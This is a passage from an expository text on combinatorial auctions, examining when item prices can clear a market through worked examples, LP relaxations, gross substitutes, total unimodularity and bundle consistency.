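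Suppose both prices rise together from zero. Below 1.5, bidder 1 wants two items and bidder 2 wants one, but the seller has only two. Just above 1.5, bidder 1 drops out and total demand falls to one. At exactly 1.5, bidder 1 is indifferent between the pair and nothing, so total demand is either three or one, never two. The LP reaches two by averaging these cases, which gives bidder 1 half of each licence, but the seller cannot split a licence.

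F1 still fails if bidder 1's value for the pair changes from 3 to any other $w$ strictly between 0 and 4. The same half-and-half split is worth $w/2 + 2$, and the best whole allocation is worth the larger of $w$ and 2. The split is worth more throughout that range, so the market has no clearing prices there. The integrality gap is largest at $w = 2$, where the split raises the total from 2 to 3. When $w \ge 4$, the prices (2, 2) clear the market.

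Jagadeesan and Teytelboym give a version with fruit, which they trace to work by Claude Henry in 1970 and to Kelso and Crawford. One buyer values an apple and a banana together at a dollar, another would pay a dollar for either, and the seller has one of each and won't cut them. In both versions, the two goods are complements for one bidder and substitutes for the other. This leaves open whether clearing prices exist when the bidders agree.

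### Market F2: everyone sees complements

Linear clearing prices do exist if there are only two items and everyone sees them as complements. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym point out that such a market has the same structure as one where everyone sees the items as substitutes. This no longer holds with three items.

Roughgarden mentions that a suitable pair of single-minded bidders, who each want one particular package, can replace bidder 2 in F1. The example needs a third item, C. One new bidder wants A and C together, the other wants B and C together, and each would pay up to 2. Only one of them can win because there is one copy of C, so together they act like a single bidder who wants A or B. Bidder 1 still values AB at 3. The efficient allocation gives AB to bidder 1 and leaves C unsold, so C's price must be zero. A and B must then cost at least 2 each, or a losing bidder would want to buy,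 which gives the same contradiction as before.

In market F2, the symmetric case, three bidders want AB, BC and AC respectively, and each values its package at 1. Any two of these packages share an item, so only one bidder can win and $V^* = 1$.

Suppose some prices cleared this market, with AB going to the bidder who wants it. Then C is unsold, so its price is zero. The bidder who wants BC accepts getting nothing only if B costs at least 1, and the bidder who wants AC accepts it only if A costs at least 1. A and B together would then cost at least 2, but the winner pays at most 1 for them, so no such prices exist.

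In the LP, each bidder can receive half of its package. Each item appears in two of the three packages, so the halves use up every item exactly, and the total value is 1.5. Item prices of 0.5 prove that this is the maximum. At these prices every pair costs 1, so no bidder can gain anything and $W$ equals the price of the supply, 1.5. Complementary slackness holds because each bidder is indifferent between its pair and nothing. The integrality gap is 0.5, which is half the value of the best allocation of whole packages.

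No bidder in F2 regards any two items as substitutes, so none plays the part of bidder 2. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym explain where the conflict comes from with a thought experiment about apples, bananas and coconuts, any two of which are complements. Suppose that sellers offer bananas only in a bundle with an apple. Anyone who wants a banana alone has to buy the bundle and sell the apple. If coconuts become more expensive, people want fewer bananas, so they sell fewer surplus apples, and apples become scarcer. A higher price for coconuts raises the net demand for apples through this channel, as if the two were substitutes, although they are also direct complements. Bundling changes only how the goods are presented, so it cannot create or remove clearing prices, and the conflict between substitutes and complements was already present without it.

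The conflict in F2 arises only with the full cycle of three pairs. Without the bidder who wants AC, the market clears with B priced at 1 and A and C free.

The ratio of the LP value to $V^*$ has no upper limit. Roughgarden describes a way to turn any graph into a market. Each edge is an item, and each vertex is a bidder who wants all the edges that meet there, at a value of 1. A triangle gives market F2. A graph with 10 vertices and an edge between every two of them gives a market with 10 bidders and 45 items. Every two bidders compete for some item, so $V^*$ is still 1. But exactly two bidders want each item, so the LP can give each bidder half of its package, for a total value of 5. Item prices of 1/9 give the dual the same value, so 5 is the LP optimum. With $n$ bidders, the LP value is $n/2$ and $V^*$ remains 1.

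### Why the possibility of splitting matters

A fractional allocation can rule out linear clearing prices even though nobody can carry it out. If prices clear, $W$ equals $V^*$ at those prices. Since $W$ is an upper bound on the value of every allocation, fractional or whole, no fractional allocation can then be worth more than the efficient whole one. In F1 and F2, some fractional allocation is worth more, so no linear prices clear. Under item prices, half of a package costs half as much as the whole, so these prices can support an allocation only if it is still optimal when bidders may take fractions. If the items could be divided, and half of a package gave half of its value, the prices of 0.5 in market F2 would be ordinary clearing prices.

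The bidders in F2 cannot achieve the LP's fractional allocation by taking turns or drawing lots. Only one of them can hold a complete pair at any moment, so they cannot each have a pair half of the time, and any timetable or lottery over feasible allocations is worth at most $V^*$ on average. We can read each bidder's fractions in the LP as the odds in a separate lottery, but the item constraints then require only that the expected use of each item stays within its supply. In F2, three independent coin tosses would give two or more bidders the right to a pair half of the time.

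The same obstacle appears in the marginal value of supply. Suppose prices $p$ clear the market. An extra copy of item $j$ could then raise the highest total value by at most $p_j$, since otherwise some bidders would already be getting less than their best utility at these prices. For the same reason, removing a copy would lower the highest total value by at least $p_j$. Any clearing price of an item therefore lies between the gain from an extra copy and the loss from removing one. In the table, bidders can use at most one copy of each item, as before.

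| Market | Item | Gain from an extra copy | Loss from removing a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | A | 4 | 6 |
| S | B | 2 | 5 |
| F1 | A or B | 2 | 1 |
| F2 | A, B or C | 1 | 0 |

In market S, the limits are exactly the lowest and highest clearing prices of each item. In F1, a second copy of A would raise the total value by 2, because bidder 2 could buy it without changing what bidder 1 gets. Losing the only copy would lower the total value by only 1, because B would go to bidder 2 instead. A clearing price for A would have to be at least 2 and at most 1, so none exists. Lahiri cites a similar earlier result, in which clearing prices exist if and only if the highest total value, as a function of the supply, is "locally concave" at the actual supply. Roughly, this means that supply must have diminishing returns at that point.

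Patterns like these are common in real auctions. Schwarz (2021), in *Designing Large-Scale Auction Markets*, concludes that linear clearing prices generally don't exist in real auction markets because of bidders' complementarities. One market in that dissertation sells capacity on more than 34,000 road segments in Berlin. A company moving traffic across the city needs every segment of a route, and one missing segment makes the others useless, much as in F2. Bikhchandani and Ostroy's larger linear programs can exclude the troublesome splits, but their dual prices are for packages, not individual items.

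### Solving the LP with demand queries

The configuration LP has about ten million unknowns in an auction with 20 items, and the number doubles with each additional item. Writing it down requires every bidder's value for every package, but an auctioneer can solve it by asking a moderate number of demand queries at item prices. Blumrosen and Nisan (2005) give the general method in *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I* and credit the basic observation to Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal.

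The method works on the dual, which has only $n + m$ unknowns, a utility for each bidder and a price for each item, but a constraint for every bidder and package. The ellipsoid method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, can handle this many constraints. It keeps a region that must contain the best solution and tests the point at its centre. If the centre violates a constraint, the algorithm discards the part of the region on the wrong side of that constraint. If the centre satisfies every constraint, the algorithm discards the part where the objective is higher. The region shrinks fast enough that the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the number of bidders, items and digits in the values.

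For each point it tests, the algorithm needs only one violated constraint, or confirmation that there is none, so it doesn't need a full list. Bidder $i$'s constraints are $u_i \ge v_i(x) - p \cdot x$ for all packages $x$. The hardest to satisfy is the one for the package with the highest utility at prices $p$, which is the package a demand query returns. If that constraint holds, so do all of bidder $i$'s others. One demand query per bidder therefore replaces checking a million constraints per bidder.

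Suppose the algorithm tests prices (1, 1) in market F1, with utilities of 0 for bidder 1 and 1 for bidder 2. Bidder 1 answers that it wants the pair, which is worth 3 to it and costs 2. Its utility would be 1, more than the proposed 0, so the algorithm has found a violated constraint. At prices (1.5, 1.5) with utilities 0 and 0.5, neither bidder's answer reveals a violated constraint.

The auctioneer also has to know what the reported package is worth to the bidder. It could ask directly, but Blumrosen and Nisan show that further demand queries are enough. The auctioneer makes the items in some package free and all others prohibitively expensive, except for one additional item. It then varies that item's price to find the point at which the bidder stops taking it, which is the value the item adds to the package. Building the package up one item at a time in this way gives its full value after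 $mt$ queries, where $t$ is the number of binary digits in a value. With 20 items and values up to about a million, that is 400 queries.

So far this gives the value $L^*$ and prices that minimise $W$. To find an optimal fractional allocation as well, we keep only the constraints that the algorithm encountered. Dropping the rest doesn't change the dual's optimal value. Each remaining constraint corresponds to one bidder and one package, so the dual of this reduced program is a configuration LP with few enough packages for any ordinary solver to handle. All other packages get a fraction of zero.

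Blumrosen and Nisan do not propose this as a practical auction. They assume that bidders answer every query truthfully, and a polynomial number of queries can still be far more than any company would answer. The result matters here because an auctioneer can find $L^*$ with a polynomial number of demand queries for any valuations, even though the similar-looking task of finding $V^*$ can be far harder.

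### When allocation is harder than demand

Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2015), in *Why Prices Need Algorithms*, turn this difference into an argument about existence. They compare two computational problems for a given class of valuations. The demand problem is to find one bidder's best package at given item prices, and the allocation problem is to find an efficient allocation across all bidders.

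Suppose every market with valuations from the class has linear clearing prices. Then $L^*$ equals $V^*$ in all of these markets, so an algorithm that can solve the demand problem can find $V^*$ by computing $L^*$ with the method above, which takes only polynomially more work. The allocation problem is therefore no harder than the demand problem, up to a polynomial factor. If the allocation problem is harder by more than a polynomial factor, some market in the class has no linear clearing prices.

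Single-minded bidders are an easy example. Solving the demand problem for such a bidder only requires comparing the price of the package it wants with the bidder's value for that package. The allocation problem is to choose the most valuable set of packages that don't overlap. This is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for many other problems for which none is known. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. If they are right, some markets with single-minded bidders have no clearing prices.

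Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen apply the argument to two further classes of valuations. Under a budget-additive valuation, a package is worth the sum of its items' values or a fixed cap, whichever is lower. Under a positive graphical valuation, each item and each pair of items has a non-negative value, and a package is worth the total for the items and pairs it contains.

| Valuations | Demand problem | Allocation problem |
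|---|---|---|
| Single-minded | one comparison | NP-hard (set packing) |
| Budget-additive, small whole numbers | polynomial (dynamic programming) | NP-hard (bin packing) |
| Positive graphical | polynomial (items only reinforce each other) | NP-hard (exact cover by sets of three) |

Roughgarden acknowledges that it is strange to rest an economic conclusion on an unproven conjecture about algorithms. Whether a market has clearing prices depends only on a finite list of numbers, and one explicit example of a market without them is enough to show that its class doesn't guarantee them. Roughgarden adds that a proof of NP-hardness usually suggests which markets to try. Market F2 is such an example for two rows of the table, since its bidders are single-minded and their valuations are also positive graphical.

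A market with budget-additive valuations can fail the test with only three items and three bidders. Bidder 1 values A at 1, B at 1 and C at 2, with a cap of 2. Bidder 2 values A and B at 1 each, with a cap of 1, and values C at 0. Bidder 3 values only C, at 1. No allocation of whole packages is worth more than 3. A fractional allocation that gives bidder 1 half of AB and half of C, bidder 2 half of A and half of B, and bidder 3 half of C is worth 3.5, and $W$ is also 3.5 at prices of 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C. The market therefore has no clearing prices, even though it has no complements in the everyday sense of a bidder valuing a package at more than the sum of its parts.

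If bidders may have any valuations, the argument works without the conjecture. Blumrosen and Nisan cite a theorem of Nisan and Segal that, for general valuations, every query-based auction needs exponentially many queries in the worst case to find an efficient allocation. The limit comes from how much information bidders have to communicate, so faster computers or better algorithms would not remove it. If clearing prices always existed, the auctioneer could compute $V^*$ with polynomially many demand queries, then find an efficient allocation by assigning one item at a time and checking that the highest attainable value had not dropped. This would contradict the theorem, so some markets must lack clearing prices.

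The argument doesn't show how common such markets are or how badly they fail. *Minimal Regret Walrasian Equilibria for Combinatorial Markets* (Duguet, Harks and colleagues, 2026) extends it to the second question. The paper allows prices that clear only approximately and measures the failure by regret, the bidders' total shortfall from their best utilities when every unsold item is free. Suppose that for some class of valuations, even estimating $V^*$ from below to within 10% is NP-hard. Then, if P ≠ NP, some market in the class has no item prices and allocation with a regret of 10% of $L^*$ or less.

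The converse is false. When the number of items is fixed, both problems are easy because an algorithm can go through all the packages. Yet market F1 has only two items and still has no clearing prices.

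## Which valuations guarantee linear clearing prices

The linear programming test applies to one market whose valuations are all known. An auctioneer usually knows less before a sale. It may know that every airline treats the 9:00 and 9:30 slots as alternatives, but not what any airline would pay for either. The auctioneer then needs to know which kinds of valuations guarantee clearing prices for every combination of bidders who have them. Gross substitutes is the best-known condition that does. Some patterns of complements also guarantee clearing prices, but only if all the bidders fit the same pattern.

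### Gross substitutes

The gross substitutes condition comes from a model of a labour market in which firms compete for workers. Kelso and Crawford (1982), in *Job Matching, Coalition Formation, and Gross Substitutes*, showed that this market has an equilibrium if every firm regards workers as gross substitutes. Gul and Stacchetti (1999), in *Walrasian Equilibrium with Gross Substitutes*, state the condition for item prices. Suppose a bidder demands package $X$ at prices $p$, and prices then change to $q$, with none falling. The bidder's valuation satisfies gross substitutes if, for every such $p$, $X$ and $q$, the bidder demands at $q$ some package that includes every item of $X$ whose price stayed the same.

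Two bidders from the earlier examples show the difference.

| | A | B | AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 2 in market S | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Bidder 1 in market F1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

At prices (1, 1), both bidders want the pair. If B's price rises to 6, the bidder from market S switches to A alone, for a utility of 4, so it still demands A. The bidder from F1 wants nothing at the new prices. It drops A even though A still costs 1, which violates the condition.

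With two items, a valuation satisfies gross substitutes exactly when the pair is worth no more than the sum of the items' separate values. Suppose such a bidder demands the pair and B's price rises. The pair was at least as good as B alone, so A adds at least $p_A$ to the value of B. This doesn't depend on B's price, so the pair is still at least as good as B alone. A is worth at least as much alone as it adds to B, so buying A alone is at least as good as buying nothing. Some best package therefore still contains A. If the pair is instead worth more than the sum, then at prices slightly above each item's separate value, the bidder wants the pair but drops A once B becomes too expensive.

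With more items, this comparison is not enough. Gul and Stacchetti prove that gross substitutes implies submodularity, meaning that an item never adds more value to a larger package than to a smaller one contained in it, but some submodular valuations violate gross substitutes. One example is the previous section's bidder, who values A at 1, B at 1 and C at 2, with a cap of 2 on the total. At prices of 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 1.1 for C, the bidder wants AB, which gives a utility of 1 against 0.9 for C. If A's price rises to 0.8, the bidder switches to C and drops B, even though B's price has not changed.

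Gul and Stacchetti also give an equivalent condition that is often easier to work with, the single improvement property. It holds if, whenever a package is not optimal, the bidder can find a better one by adding, removing, or swapping one item. The bidder with the cap fails this condition too. At the higher price for A, AB gives a utility of 0.7 and C gives 0.9, but every such change to AB makes the bidder worse off.

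Bidders who want at most one item satisfy gross substitutes, and so do bidders who value a package at the sum of its items' values. Gul and Stacchetti list several cases in between. A bidder may count only the $k$ most valuable items in a package, or may add up all the item values and subtract a handling cost that depends on the number of items and grows by more with each one.

### Why rising prices lead to a clearing outcome

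In Kelso and Crawford's proof, firms raise salaries to attract workers. Gul and Stacchetti point out that the result implies that clearing item prices exist. The proof is easiest to follow in an auction with one copy of each of $m$ items.

All prices start at zero and nobody holds anything. A bidder can keep an item it holds at the current price $p_j$, but must pay $p_j + \varepsilon$ to take an item it does not hold. As long as some bidder is not holding a best package at the prices it faces, that bidder takes the additional items it wants. The price of each item taken rises by $\varepsilon$, and its previous holder, if any, loses it.

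When a bidder loses items to a rival, those items become more expensive, while the items the bidder still holds cost it the same as before. Under gross substitutes, some best package for the bidder therefore still includes everything it has left. No bidder ever wants to return an item, so an item that someone has taken never goes back to the seller.

Each step raises at least one price, and no bidder takes an item that costs more than all the items are worth to it, so the process stops. Every bidder then holds a best package at the prices it faces. Those prices exceed the posted prices by at most $\varepsilon$ per item, so each bidder's shortfall at the posted prices is at most $m\varepsilon$. Unsold items still have a price of zero, so by the gap identity, $W$ exceeds the value of the final allocation by at most $nm\varepsilon$, where $n$ is the number of bidders. The minimum of $W$ therefore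 exceeds $V^*$ by at most $nm\varepsilon$. This holds for every positive $\varepsilon$, and neither the minimum of $W$ nor $V^*$ depends on $\varepsilon$, so the two are equal and clearing prices exist.

Here is the process in market S with steps of 1.

| Bidder who moves | Prices it faces (A, B) | Takes | Posted prices afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | A and B | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 2) | A and B | (2, 2) |
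| 1 | (3, 3) | A | (3, 2) |

Bidder 2 now holds B at 2 and would have to pay 4 for A. Holding both items would give it the same utility as holding B alone, so the process stops at the efficient allocation. The prices (3, 2) don't quite clear, because bidder 2 would also want A at a price of 3. The clearing gap is 1. With smaller price steps, the process ends closer to (4, 2), the lowest clearing prices.

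In F1, the two bidders push both prices up to about 1.5. Bidder 1 then no longer wants the pair but may still hold one of the items, which on its own is worth nothing to it. Package bidding is meant to remove this exposure risk.

### The range of clearing prices

Gul and Stacchetti show that under gross substitutes the clearing prices form a lattice. If two price lists clear the market, so does the list that takes the higher of the two prices for each item, and so does the list that takes the lower. In market S, (6, 4) and (5, 5) both clear, and so do (6, 5) and (5, 4). One clearing list therefore has the lowest clearing price for every item at once, and another has the highest. An item's lowest clearing price is then exactly the previous section's lower bound, the gain from an extra copy, and its highest is exactly the upper bound, the loss from removing one.

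Complements can destroy this structure even when clearing prices exist. Suppose two bidders want only the pair AB, at values of 4 and 3. Any nonnegative prices for A and B that sum to between 3 and 4 clear the market, including (3, 0) and (0, 3). But taking the lower of these two prices for each item gives (0, 0), where both bidders want the pair, and taking the higher gives (3, 3), where neither does. An auctioneer who raises prices from zero therefore has no single lowest set of clearing prices to reach.

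Existence and the lattice both follow from a form of concavity for functions of whole items, as *Discrete Convex Analysis* explains. If two people share a valuation $v$ that satisfies gross substitutes, they can exchange items between their packages $X$ and $Y$ in a particular way. When the first hands over any item that the second lacks, the second can always keep their total value from falling by returning either nothing or one item that the first originally lacked. Similarly, for a concave function of ordinary numbers, moving two points towards each other never lowers the sum of the function's values. *A note on Kelso and Crawford's gross substitutes condition* (2003) proves that the exchange property, known as M♮-concavity, is equivalent to gross substitutes. The bidder with the cap of 2 fails it. If one person holds AB and the other holds C, the packages are worth 4 in total, but handing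 over A leaves a total of 3, whether or not C comes back.

### How far the guarantee extends

Bidder 2 in market F1 has a unit-demand valuation, meaning that a package is worth only as much as its best item. Gul and Stacchetti prove that any bidder whose valuation violates gross substitutes can be combined with some group of unit-demand bidders to form a market without clearing prices. Therefore, if a class of valuations contains all unit-demand valuations and guarantees clearing prices, every valuation in it must satisfy gross substitutes.

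The proof starts from a failure of single improvement. At some prices $p$, the bidder could do better than package $X$, but not by any single change. Let $Y$ be the better package that differs least from $X$, and suppose it adds at least two items to $X$. (The case where it only drops two or more items is similar.) Now add unit-demand bidders as follows:

- for each item in neither $X$ nor $Y$, a bidder who will outbid everyone for it
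- for each item in $X$ but not in $Y$, a bidder who will pay exactly its price in $p$
- for each item in $Y$ but not in $X$, a bidder who will pay slightly more than its price in $p$
- one further bidder who wants any single item that is in $Y$ but not in $X$, and will outbid everyone for it

No prices can satisfy the original bidder. The last bidder must win one of the items that $Y$ adds, so the original bidder cannot have all of $Y$. If the original bidder wins some but not all of those items, it pays more than $p$ for a package that was no better than $X$ even at $p$, so it would rather have $X$. If it wins none of them, the prices of those items are low enough that it would rather have $Y$.

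Changing the prices during the sale does not help. *On the Power and Limits of Dynamic Pricing in Combinatorial Markets* (2020) uses similar unit-demand buyers to prove the corresponding theorem for sellers who update item prices as buyers arrive.

Gul and Stacchetti conclude that gross substitutes is, in a sense, necessary for clearing prices to exist. Danilov, Koshevoy and Lang (2001), in *Substitutes, complements and equilibrium in two-sided market models*, call this "a slight overstatement". The theorem is correct, but it leaves two possibilities open. Particular markets with complements can still clear, as F1 does when bidder 1 values the pair at 4 or more. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* also points out that a class that excludes some unit-demand bidders may include complements and still guarantee clearing prices. Leaving out such bidders is reasonable in many auctions.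 For example, if A is a left shoe and B the matching right shoe, no bidder regards them as alternatives.

### Two groups of complementary items

Sun and Yang (2006), in *Equilibria and Indivisibilities*, prove that clearing prices exist if the items can be split into two groups such that every bidder sees items in the same group as substitutes and items in different groups as complements. Gross substitutes is the special case in which one group is empty. For example, an airline planning one flight sees take-off slots as substitutes for each other, and likewise landing slots at the destination, but sees a take-off slot and a landing slot as complements.

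The result is less surprising if we count the landing slots an airline goes without instead of the ones it gets. When take-off slots become more expensive, the airline wants fewer landing slots, so it goes without more of them. Take-off slots and forgone landing slots are therefore substitutes, and after this relabelling, so are all the goods in the market. The same relabelling explains why linear clearing prices still exist when there are two items that everyone sees as complements.

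Market F2 has three items, any two of which are complements for some bidder. The trick requires items in the same group to be substitutes, but dividing three items into two groups always puts at least two of them together, so the trick can't be applied to F2.

Danilov and colleagues study a different market, in which all items can be complements. Each item is a deal between one particular seller and one particular buyer, so buyers never compete for the same item. Clearing prices exist if deals are complements for both buyers and sellers. For a seller, this means that supplying one buyer makes it cheaper to supply another. Makers of software or other information goods often have such costs. If buyers and sellers disagree about which deals are complements, clearing prices may not exist.

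### Items in a row

Suppose the items have a natural order, like hours on a machine or neighbouring blocks of spectrum, and each bidder wants one particular unbroken run of them. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym trace the existence result for such patterns to Greenberg and Weber (1986), in *Strong Tiebout equilibrium under restricted preferences domain*. With three items ordered A, B, C, let one bidder want AB at 3, another BC at 3, and a third ABC at 4. The third bidder should win, and prices of 0 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C clear the market. Replacing the third bidder with one who wants A and C without B can give market F2 (with different numbers). That package has a gap, so it falls outside the pattern.

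The condition has to cover how a bidder's demand changes, as well as which packages it values. Suppose a bidder values B at 10 and ABC at 13, and gains nothing from A or C unless it has all three. B and ABC are both unbroken runs, but the bidder will buy B at any moderate price and then treat A and C as a package worth 3. Suppose it competes with the two bidders who want AB and BC at 3 each, and the seller has two copies of B and one each of A and C. The best allocation of whole packages is worth 13. A fractional allocation that gives each rival half of its pair, and this bidder half of B alone and half of ABC, is worth 14.5, so the market has no linear clearing prices.

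### Pairwise interactions that form a tree

In the previous section, the graphical valuations had only positive adjustments for having two particular items together. An adjustment can also be negative, which makes the two items substitutes. The adjustments can be drawn as a graph, with a line between two items if some bidder has an adjustment for that pair. According to Jagadeesan and Teytelboym, Candogan and colleagues proved in 2015 that clearing prices exist if the lines form a tree, with no closed loops, and the bidders agree on the sign of each adjustment. Their proof used Bikhchandani and Mamer's linear programming test.

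When there is one copy of each item, we can see why the test succeeds by turning any fractional allocation into a lottery. Let $f_{ij}$ be the fraction of item $j$ that bidder $i$ receives across all its packages, counting the seller as another bidder who receives whatever is left. We start with one item and choose its owner at random, with bidder $i$ receiving item $j$ with probability $f_{ij}$. We then move outwards along the tree, choosing an owner for each new item according to that item's own probabilities. We give the new item and its neighbour the same owner as often as these probabilities allow if the two are complements, and as rarely as they allow if the two are substitutes.

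Each bidder then wins each complementary pair at least as often as in the fractional allocation, and each pair of substitutes no more often. The lottery is therefore worth at least as much on average as the fractional allocation. Every draw allocates whole items and is worth at most $V^*$, so the fractional allocation is also worth at most $V^*$.

Both conditions are necessary for this argument. In a loop, the last line joins two items whose owners we have already chosen. If bidders disagree about a sign, the same two items would need to go together as often as possible for one bidder and as rarely as possible for another.

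Whether clearing prices exist also depends on the number of copies of each item. Suppose items A, B and C are worth something only together with a hub item H. Bidder 1 gains 1 from having A with H and 1 from having B with H. Bidder 2 gains the same from A and C, and bidder 3 from B and C. Bidder 4 values H alone at 1. The lines form a star, which is a tree, and the bidders agree on every sign. With one copy of each item, clearing prices exist. With a second copy of H, they don't, because the best allocation is worth 3, while giving each of the first three bidders half of its three-item package and bidder 4 half of H is worth 3.5.

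### The unimodularity condition

Danilov, Koshevoy and Murota found a more general condition in 2001, and Baldwin and Klemperer developed a geometric version of it in 2019. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym describe both. To apply the condition, we list the ways a bidder can switch between packages when indifferent between them. We write each switch as a column of numbers, with 1 for an item the bidder gains, −1 for one it gives up, and 0 for the rest. A bidder who wants only the pair AB switches between nothing and AB, which we write as (1, 1). A bidder who wants either A or B may switch from B to A, which we write as (1, −1).

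Baldwin and Klemperer obtain these columns from a map of the price lists at which a bidder has more than one best bundle. These price lists form flat surfaces, and the change in demand across each surface is perpendicular to it. A list of permitted columns defines what they call a demand type.

A list is totally unimodular if every square block formed by choosing some of its rows and columns has a determinant of 0, 1 or −1. If all bidders' switches belong to one totally unimodular list, and each bidder wants at most one copy of each item, clearing prices exist. Baldwin and Klemperer also prove that if a list contains the single items but is not totally unimodular, some market with switches from that list has no clearing prices.

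Determinants matter because they decide whether we can combine the switches in whole numbers to match the supply. In F2, the bidders' switches are their three packages:

$$\det \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 2 .$$

The only way to combine AB, BC and AC into one copy of each item is to take half of each, and this fractional allocation prevents clearing prices from existing. Solving such equations involves dividing by the determinant, so a determinant of 2 can produce halves, while 1 or −1 always gives whole numbers. Market F1 fails for the same reason, since the columns (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a determinant of −2.

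| Pattern | Switches in demand | Totally unimodular? |
|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes | gain one item, lose one item, or swap one for another | yes |
| Two groups | the same within a group; gain or lose one item of each group together | yes |
| Items in a row | gain or lose an unbroken run | yes |
| Market F1 | gain the pair; swap one item for the other | no |
| Market F2 | gain AB, BC or AC | no |

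Under gross substitutes, each column has at most one 1 and one −1, a standard sufficient condition for a matrix to be totally unimodular. The matrix for two groups is also totally unimodular. Changing the sign of every row in the second group turns the matrix's columns into those of gross substitutes, and these sign changes do not affect the absolute value of any determinant.

The condition also covers markets that the older results don't. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym use an example with four items in a ring. Four bidders want the neighbouring pairs AB, BC, CD and DA, a fifth wants all four items, and a sixth values each item separately. The list of switches is totally unimodular, so the market always clears, however many copies of each item there are. Without the fifth bidder, we could put A and C in one group and B and D in the other, but that bidder sees A and C as complements, which rules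 this grouping out. Danilov, Koshevoy and Lang showed in 2013 that no repackaging of the items makes them substitutes for everyone, so we can't use Kelso and Crawford's theorem to explain why these markets clear.

### Bundle consistency

Total unimodularity is a property of a matrix, which makes it hard to tell what bidders must have in common. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym restate the condition in terms of substitutes and complements. F2 shows that agreement about single items is not enough, so they also require agreement about bundles.

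A price effect is the change in a bidder's demand when the price of one item falls. The relevant bundles are the single items and the price effects in which the bidder gains or loses at most one copy of any item. A relevant bundle can include a sale. For example, if a bidder swaps B for A when A becomes cheaper, the bundle consists of buying A and selling B.

Suppose that traders can buy and sell only certain bundles. There are as many of these bundles as there are items in the market, and any package is some combination of them. Preferences are bundle-consistent if, for every such set of bundles, any two bundles in the set are either substitutes for all bidders or complements for all bidders.

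The fruit thought experiment in the previous section used one such choice. For a numerical example, suppose each value in F2 is raised from 1 to 3, and people can trade A, the bundle AB, and C. At first, A costs 1, AB costs 2, and C costs 3. The bidder who wants A and B buys the bundle, and the other two buy nothing because their packages would cost 4. Then C's price falls to 1.

- The bidder who wants B and C now buys the bundle and C, and sells the A it doesn't need. Its net demand for A goes from 0 to −1.
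- The bidder who wants A and C buys both. Its demand for A goes from 0 to 1.

So A and C are now substitutes for the first of these bidders and complements for the second, which is the same disagreement as in F1.

If we replace the bidder who wants A and C with one who would pay 4 for all three items, then this new bidder buys the bundle AB and C when C's price falls to 1. Its demand for separate units of A does not change. Only the bidder who sells A reacts in the market for A, so nobody disagrees about A and C. The bidders now want AB, BC and ABC, which are all unbroken runs of the sequence A, B, C.

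If each bidder wants at most one copy of each item, bundle consistency guarantees clearing prices. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym prove this by showing that preferences are bundle-consistent exactly when the list of all bidders' price effects is totally unimodular. This equivalence also gives a practical test for bundle consistency, which takes time polynomial in the number of items once the price effects are known, though finding them would be the hard part in a real auction.

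The resulting guarantees are mathematically equivalent to those of Danilov, Koshevoy and Murota, so the new theorem adds no classes of valuations to theirs. It explains in economic terms why those classes guarantee linear clearing prices, and shows that every failure reduces to a disagreement like the one in F1, once we take bundles into account.

Baldwin and Klemperer had described the columns of a demand type as the possible changes in demand after a small, typical change in prices. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym show that this is wrong if several prices change together, which is why the definition changes only one price at a time. For example, someone who values A and B separately at 1 each will start buying both if both prices fall from just above 1 to just below it. Demand then changes by (1, 1), although this bidder's only columns are the single items.

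### What "essentially necessary" means

Jagadeesan and Teytelboym call bundle consistency "essentially necessary" for existence. It can't be necessary in every market, because some markets clear even though the bidders disagree. Their theorem is about classes of valuations that meet two requirements:

1. If a valuation is in the class, so is the valuation obtained by adding a fixed non-negative amount for each copy of an item.
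2. For each item, the class includes a bidder who chooses only between that item and nothing, or who at least has both of these options.

If every market with valuations from such a class has clearing prices, the valuations in the class are bundle-consistent.

F1 shows why the first requirement matters. If bidder 1 values the pair at 4 instead of 3, prices of (2, 2) clear the market even though the bidders disagree about A and B. Now add 1 to bidder 2's value for each item, making its values for A, B and the pair 3, 3 and 4. The best allocation is still worth 4, but giving bidder 1 half of the pair and bidder 2 half of each item is worth 5, so the same disagreement now rules out clearing prices. A class that meets the first requirement contains both versions of bidder 2, so the existence of clearing prices for the first version doesn't guarantee them for the whole class.

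The general proof works the same way. If some bidder in the class sees two bundles as complements and another sees them as substitutes, we can add amounts to their values until the conflict arises at the same prices for both. Additional bidders, which the second requirement provides, fix the prices of everything else. The two bundles then can't both clear.

The first requirement holds for any class of valuations that restricts how demand responds to prices at all prices, such as gross substitutes. It fails for conditions on a whole set of valuations, such as Bikhchandani and Mamer's test, which depends on the exact values. An auctioneer can therefore apply the test directly if all the values are known, but needs bundle consistency if the only information available is how bidders see the items.

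Gul and Stacchetti's theorem applies only to classes that contain every unit-demand bidder, which excludes settings where no bidder regards the items as alternatives. The newer theorem is stronger in that it requires much less of a class, so it covers classes made up entirely of complements.

### Several copies of an item

Copies of the same item can be complements. Suppose the two licences in F1 are identical and have a single price. Bidder 1 values two copies at 3 and one copy at nothing, and bidder 2 wants only one copy, which it values at 2. The efficient allocation gives both copies to bidder 1. Bidder 2 accepts this only if the price is at least 2, but bidder 1 will pay at most 1.5 per copy. A condition that compares different kinds of items does not rule out this case, because there is only one kind of item.

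Danilov and colleagues warn that the original gross substitutes condition is too weak to guarantee clearing prices when a bidder can want more than one copy of an item. The usual remedy, which Paes Leme and Wong use, is to treat every copy as a separate item and apply gross substitutes to the copies. Schwarz notes that the literature calls this condition strong substitutes. Shioura and Tamura (2015) survey it and several related conditions in *Gross Substitutes Condition and Discrete Concavity for Multi-Unit Valuations*.

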